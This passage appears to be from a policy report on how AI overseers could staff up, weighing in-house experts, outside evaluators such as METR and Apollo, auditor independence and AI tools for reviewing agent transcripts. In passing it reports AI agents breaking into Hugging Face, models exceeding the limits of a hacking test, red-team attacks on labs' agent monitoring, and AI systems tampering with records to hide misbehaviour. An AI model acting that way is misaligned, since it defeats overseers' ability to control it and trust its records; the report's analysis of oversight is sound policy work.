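| Emergency decisions | Judgement, law and knowledge of how companies use the model | The latest test results, direct contact with the lab and legal power to act | One on call |

Labs increasingly use their models to help develop the next ones, and an overseer will want to know whether this is about to speed up progress. A lab could truthfully say that AI writes most of its code even if people still choose every important experiment. Someone who has recently done AI research can tell which tasks used to slow it down and whether AI now does them. A general evaluator could test the model on research tasks, but would find it harder to judge whether those tasks resemble the lab's real work.

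Emergencies are different because officials often cannot wait for experts to agree. If a lab reports that someone has stolen a dangerous model, officials may have to decide what to do within hours. An adviser with up-to-date knowledge of frontier AI can explain what the thief could do with the model. But officials also need to know what the law allows and how much disruption the public would accept, which people don't learn by working at a lab.

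To estimate roughly how many people up to date with frontier work an overseer might need, suppose it supervises five labs that each complete two major training runs and release two models a year.

| Work for frontier-current staff (illustration) | Assumption | Person-weeks a year |
|---|---|---|
| Inspecting training runs | 10 runs, three people for four weeks each | 120 |
| Reviewing safety cases | 10 reviews, one person for three weeks each | 30 |
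| Advising on capability tests | 10 models, one person for two weeks each | 20 |
| Checking claims about automated research | 10 checks, two people for two weeks each | 40 |
| Total | | 210 |

If each person works 42 weeks a year, that comes to five full-time staff. Doubling the number to about ten, or a tenth of a technical team of 100, would leave time for emergencies and let people stay out of cases involving their old labs. If the labs trained and released models twice as often, the overseer would need about 18. These people's work depends most on knowledge that dates quickly, so the overseer would have to replace or retrain them more often than the other 80 or 90.

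The overseer would also need the right to see the training records and research logs these people would inspect. Without that access, it could use them only to advise on capability tests and review safety cases. In the illustration, that work takes 50 person-weeks a year, or little more than one full-time job.

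## Can outside auditors or AI tools stand in for in-house experts?

Outside evaluators can take over much of an overseer's testing, and AI tools can do much of its reading, but the overseer still needs its own staff to judge the quality of that work. Private and non-profit evaluators set their own pay, so civil-service pay caps do not limit whom they can hire. Since October 2026 one of them, METR, has had six people inside Anthropic with nearly the same access as the company's own risk staff. But Anthropic chose METR, and a government that relied on such arrangements would learn only what the labs agreed to let outsiders see and publish.

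### What the evaluators do and who funds them

METR tests new models before release, reviews the labs' reports on their own risks and tries to defeat the systems that labs use to monitor their AI agents. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's monitoring. In another three-week exercise, at OpenAI, a METR employee worked with someone from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people might lose control of AI. METR reports that both exercises found new vulnerabilities. They took nine person-weeks in total, which suggests that a few outsiders can do useful work if a lab gives them access.

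METR takes no money from AI companies and cannot accept donations from frontier-lab employees, including the newly rich Anthropic staff who might be most eager to give. Its funders include foundations, individual donors and Britain's AI Security Institute, and it has a small contract to help the EU AI Office assess loss-of-control risks. In August 2026 it announced that it had secured commitments of about $71 million in six months. That is seven times the US testing centre's annual budget, although the money may have to last several years.

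This independence has allowed METR to criticise labs in public. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated AI research. Among other things, METR objected to the sample size and framing of a survey Anthropic had cited.

But an evaluator can depend on a lab without taking its money. METR uses large amounts of free computing power from the labs and needs them to keep giving it access. It acknowledges in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that the need for good working relationships affected some of its decisions. It offered companies a "silent exit option", contested relatively few redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It also left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to the main assessment.

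Apollo Research studies scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developers. In January 2026 it announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation with a separate product team, whose first product would monitor AI agents (Apollo Research, 2026). Sales may help Apollo grow and pay well, but a lab could then be both its customer and the subject of its reports.

### Have the labs let evaluators in?

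In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised to embed independent evaluators at Anthropic with access like an employee's, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. By late November Anthropic had done this on a small scale, while OpenAI had agreed to pilots with much tighter limits.

Anthropic's first partner was commercial. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture, will test Anthropic's models and safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years. That averages at least $200 million a year from each, twenty times the US centre's budget. Faculty will probably want to hire many of the same people as a public overseer.

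Anthropic later gave six staff from METR, an outside evaluator, employee-level access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of access, with only METR in the highest. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the lowest and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. The six evaluators work apart from their METR colleagues, who cannot see what they learn at Anthropic, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*.

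| Evaluator and lab | What it can see | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, six people | Roughly what Anthropic's risk teams see, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Its findings, without a veto, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, six people for four months | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | Two reports, but OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information |
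| Transluce at OpenAI, six weeks from early December | A handful of models, selected alignment tests and past transcripts | A report on released models only, with possible redactions |

OpenAI announced its arrangements on 16 November. It chose four assessors: Apollo; Transluce, a non-profit research lab; METR, which will examine one large training run; and Goodfire, a company that analyses what happens inside models and whose main audience will be OpenAI's own researchers. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that the lab's access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and will decide on any request for more access, though Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

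The assessors are unlikely to learn anything by accident. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages. None of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments either, a larger gap that the blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI responds that embedded evaluation has no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

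Staff may also be afraid to talk to outside evaluators. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this, but whichever account is right, the dismissals could make other employees more careful about talking to them.

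A small team may not be able to use all the access it is given, even when that access is good. A security consultant quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* argues that six people "cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and will spend most of their time keeping up with documents. He is probably right about auditing the whole company, but six people could do a lot if they kept to a short list of questions. In the earlier illustration of an overseer's workload, the work that needs recent lab experience came to about one full-time specialist per lab.

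A private evaluator can sometimes get access where a public one cannot. A month before METR's access began, Anthropic declined to let Britain's institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release (Ticong 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*). Neither body had a legal right to see the model. If Anthropic withdrew METR's access, the government could not restore it unless a law gave it that power.

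### Laws and agreements that rely on outsiders

Illinois' SB 315 provides for annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. Companies that must be audited usually choose and pay the auditor themselves, as listed companies do for their accounts. The state then has fewer tests to run, but because a company could comply by hiring the auditor that tests least, the state still needs people who can read an audit report and notice that the auditor gave a model too few attempts at a task or never saw the version on sale.

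California's SB 813, in its 2025 form, would have let the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models, and would have given developers of certified models some protection in lawsuits. Developers could have chosen among the approved bodies and would presumably have paid them, so a strict certifier might have lost business to a lenient one. The attorney general's office would have needed enough expertise to assess each body's methods and withdraw approval from a bad one. A separate California bill, AB 1405, would create a state register of AI auditors. This would make auditors easier to trace and complain about, but officials could maintain the register without knowing whether anyone on it was competent.

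The White House accord of September 2026 requires less of the government. Executives of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and each company picks its own auditor. OpenAI says its November pilots support its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. To dispute that, an official would need to know what six weeks with a handful of models can reveal.

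Payment under the accord varies. Transluce takes no money from OpenAI for its pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. Yet Anthropic writes in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should not depend on it financially. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that anyone embedded in a lab should have no other significant business with it.

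### How can a government tell a good auditor from a bad one?

METR's criticism of Anthropic's risk report shows the difficulty of relying on outside auditors. The two organisations, both competent, disagreed about whether a survey was good evidence that automated research posed little risk. A state official without technical training could confirm that Anthropic had written a report and METR had reviewed it, but could not judge who was right. If a less careful auditor had approved the same report, the official would have had no reason to object.

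AI auditing has few agreed methods to check an auditor's work against. Researchers told NPR that evaluations often fail to predict how AI systems behave outside the test, and that the results become less reliable as systems grow more complex. A lab that can choose its auditor can therefore pick one whose methods suit it without anyone breaking a rule.

An auditor can also lose its independence after a government has come to rely on it. In early 2025 the US testing centre chose Scale AI as its first independent evaluator. The company argued in *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI* that outside testing would save the government from building its own costly testing infrastructure. A few months later Meta, which trains frontier models, bought 49% of Scale and hired its chief executive. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire outright for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire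 turned the idea down.

To weaken the tie between auditor and client, the government could license auditors, assign them to labs at random and pay them from a fund to which every lab contributes. The same kind of fund could pay for secondees. A small public team could then repeat some of the auditors' tests. At the same $460,000 a person, six evaluators at each of five labs would cost the fund $13.8 million a year.

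An experiment in pollution control provides good evidence for this combination. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to choose and pay their own environmental auditors, who often reported emissions just under the legal limit when the true figure was higher. In the experiment, run by Esther Duflo and other economists, some factories were instead assigned auditors at random. A central fund paid these auditors a fixed fee, and other technicians repeated some of their readings. The auditors became about 80% less likely to pass a reading that broke the limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

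AI audits would be harder to fix this way. A technician can measure the same chimney again, but two good evaluators may get different results because they used different methods to draw out a model's abilities. Random assignment also requires several capable auditors, and only a few small groups have tested frontier models from the inside. Some of those would have to recuse themselves because they sell something to the lab being audited.

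Repeat checks look more promising, because a small team can do them. Suppose an auditor ran 20 tests and did five of them badly. If public staff repeat four at random, they have a 72% chance of including at least one bad test. They will recognise it only if they are better at elicitation than the auditor was, so repeat checks reduce the number of experts needed but not the skill they need. The PCAOB, whose job is to supervise private auditors, still has more than 800 staff.

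If a government moved dangerous tests to outside auditors, its own team would also have to inspect the auditors' security to make sure they could contain those tests. In August 2026 OpenAI (2026) disclosed incidents at two outside testing partners in which its models had acted beyond the intended limits of a hacking test.

### How much of the work can AI tools do?

The most relevant evidence comes from a summer 2026 investigation by two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit into what OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The investigators had six days on site and far more material than they could read, so they handed much of the analysis to AI agents. They wrote that these agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers", according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't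 look independent at all* (2026). One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, added that the agents' output often missed key details or was wrong, overconfident or very hard to understand.

The three investigators could hardly have covered that much material without AI. They were specialists who knew the tools well, yet they warn against trusting the output unchecked. Ordinary officials would probably catch fewer of the mistakes.

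Users are also poor judges of how much time AI saves them. In a randomised trial in 2025, METR found that experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks in their own projects when they could use AI tools, although they believed the tools had made them faster. Models have improved so much since then that the 19% figure is out of date. An overseer should still measure for itself how much AI helps its reviewers, for example by giving similar safety cases to reviewers with and without AI and comparing how many planted errors each group finds. Nobody seems to have published such a trial for an overseer's own work.

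AI tools are attractive even if they make mistakes, because they can cost far less than human reviewers. Suppose an inspector wants to search 100,000 transcripts of AI agents at work, 20 of which show serious misconduct. Reading them all at ten minutes each would take one person about ten years. At $350,000 a year per employee, including overheads, that would cost about $3.5 million. An AI tool that used 20,000 tokens on each transcript would cost $10,000, assuming a price of $5 per million tokens.

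If the tool caught 80% of the misconduct and wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless transcripts, the inspector would have about 1,016 cases to check, 16 of them real misconduct. Checking them would take her about four weeks and cost roughly $35,000. The people would still cost more than the computing, but the total would be about $45,000 instead of $3.5 million.

The tool would have missed four cases, and the inspector would struggle to find that out. If she read 1,000 of the transcripts it had passed as harmless, she would have only about a 4% chance of finding any of them. A better check would be to hide invented cases among the transcripts. If the tool found 40 out of 50, its true success rate on cases like those would plausibly be between 67% and 89%. But the invented cases would have to be realistic, and someone who had never investigated an AI agent would probably make them too obvious.

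### Depending on the labs' own tools

The best AI tools come from the companies the overseer supervises. A lab running the model could see the overseer's questions unless a contract and technical safeguards prevented it, and could cut off access during a dispute. Using one lab's model to read another's confidential records could also leak secrets to a rival. An overseer can avoid these problems by running open-weight models on its own computers, but these are some months behind the best. Checking important results with models from two developers would also help, although both may miss the same things.

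The labs may also have better tools in-house. OpenAI has internal-only models, and Transluce may study at least one of them but cannot publish the results. If a lab's unreleased agents are more capable than anything the overseer can use, the overseer's tools may not be able to work out what those agents did. The agents may also tamper with the evidence. METR warned in October that AI systems were starting to cover up signs of misbehaviour, and urged companies to treat the software that records agents' actions as critical to security and protect it. If an agent had altered the records, the overseer's AI could miss the misbehaviour even after reading all of them.

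Even with these limits, an overseer could employ fewer people, pay them more and buy them more computing power. The US centre's $10 million could cover about 28 people at the General Schedule ceiling. If other costs per person stayed the same, it could instead cover 15 people on salaries of $400,000 and leave about $1.7 million for computing. That $1.7 million would pay for nearly 19 rounds of the large hacking test that Britain's institute uses, or almost two rounds for each of ten new models a year.

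The smaller team would probably do better at tests that computers can mark automatically, such as whether an attack on a simulated network succeeded. It would have fewer people to interview engineers, argue with a lab's lawyers or stand in for a colleague who left. It would also need a pay-scale exemption to offer $400,000.
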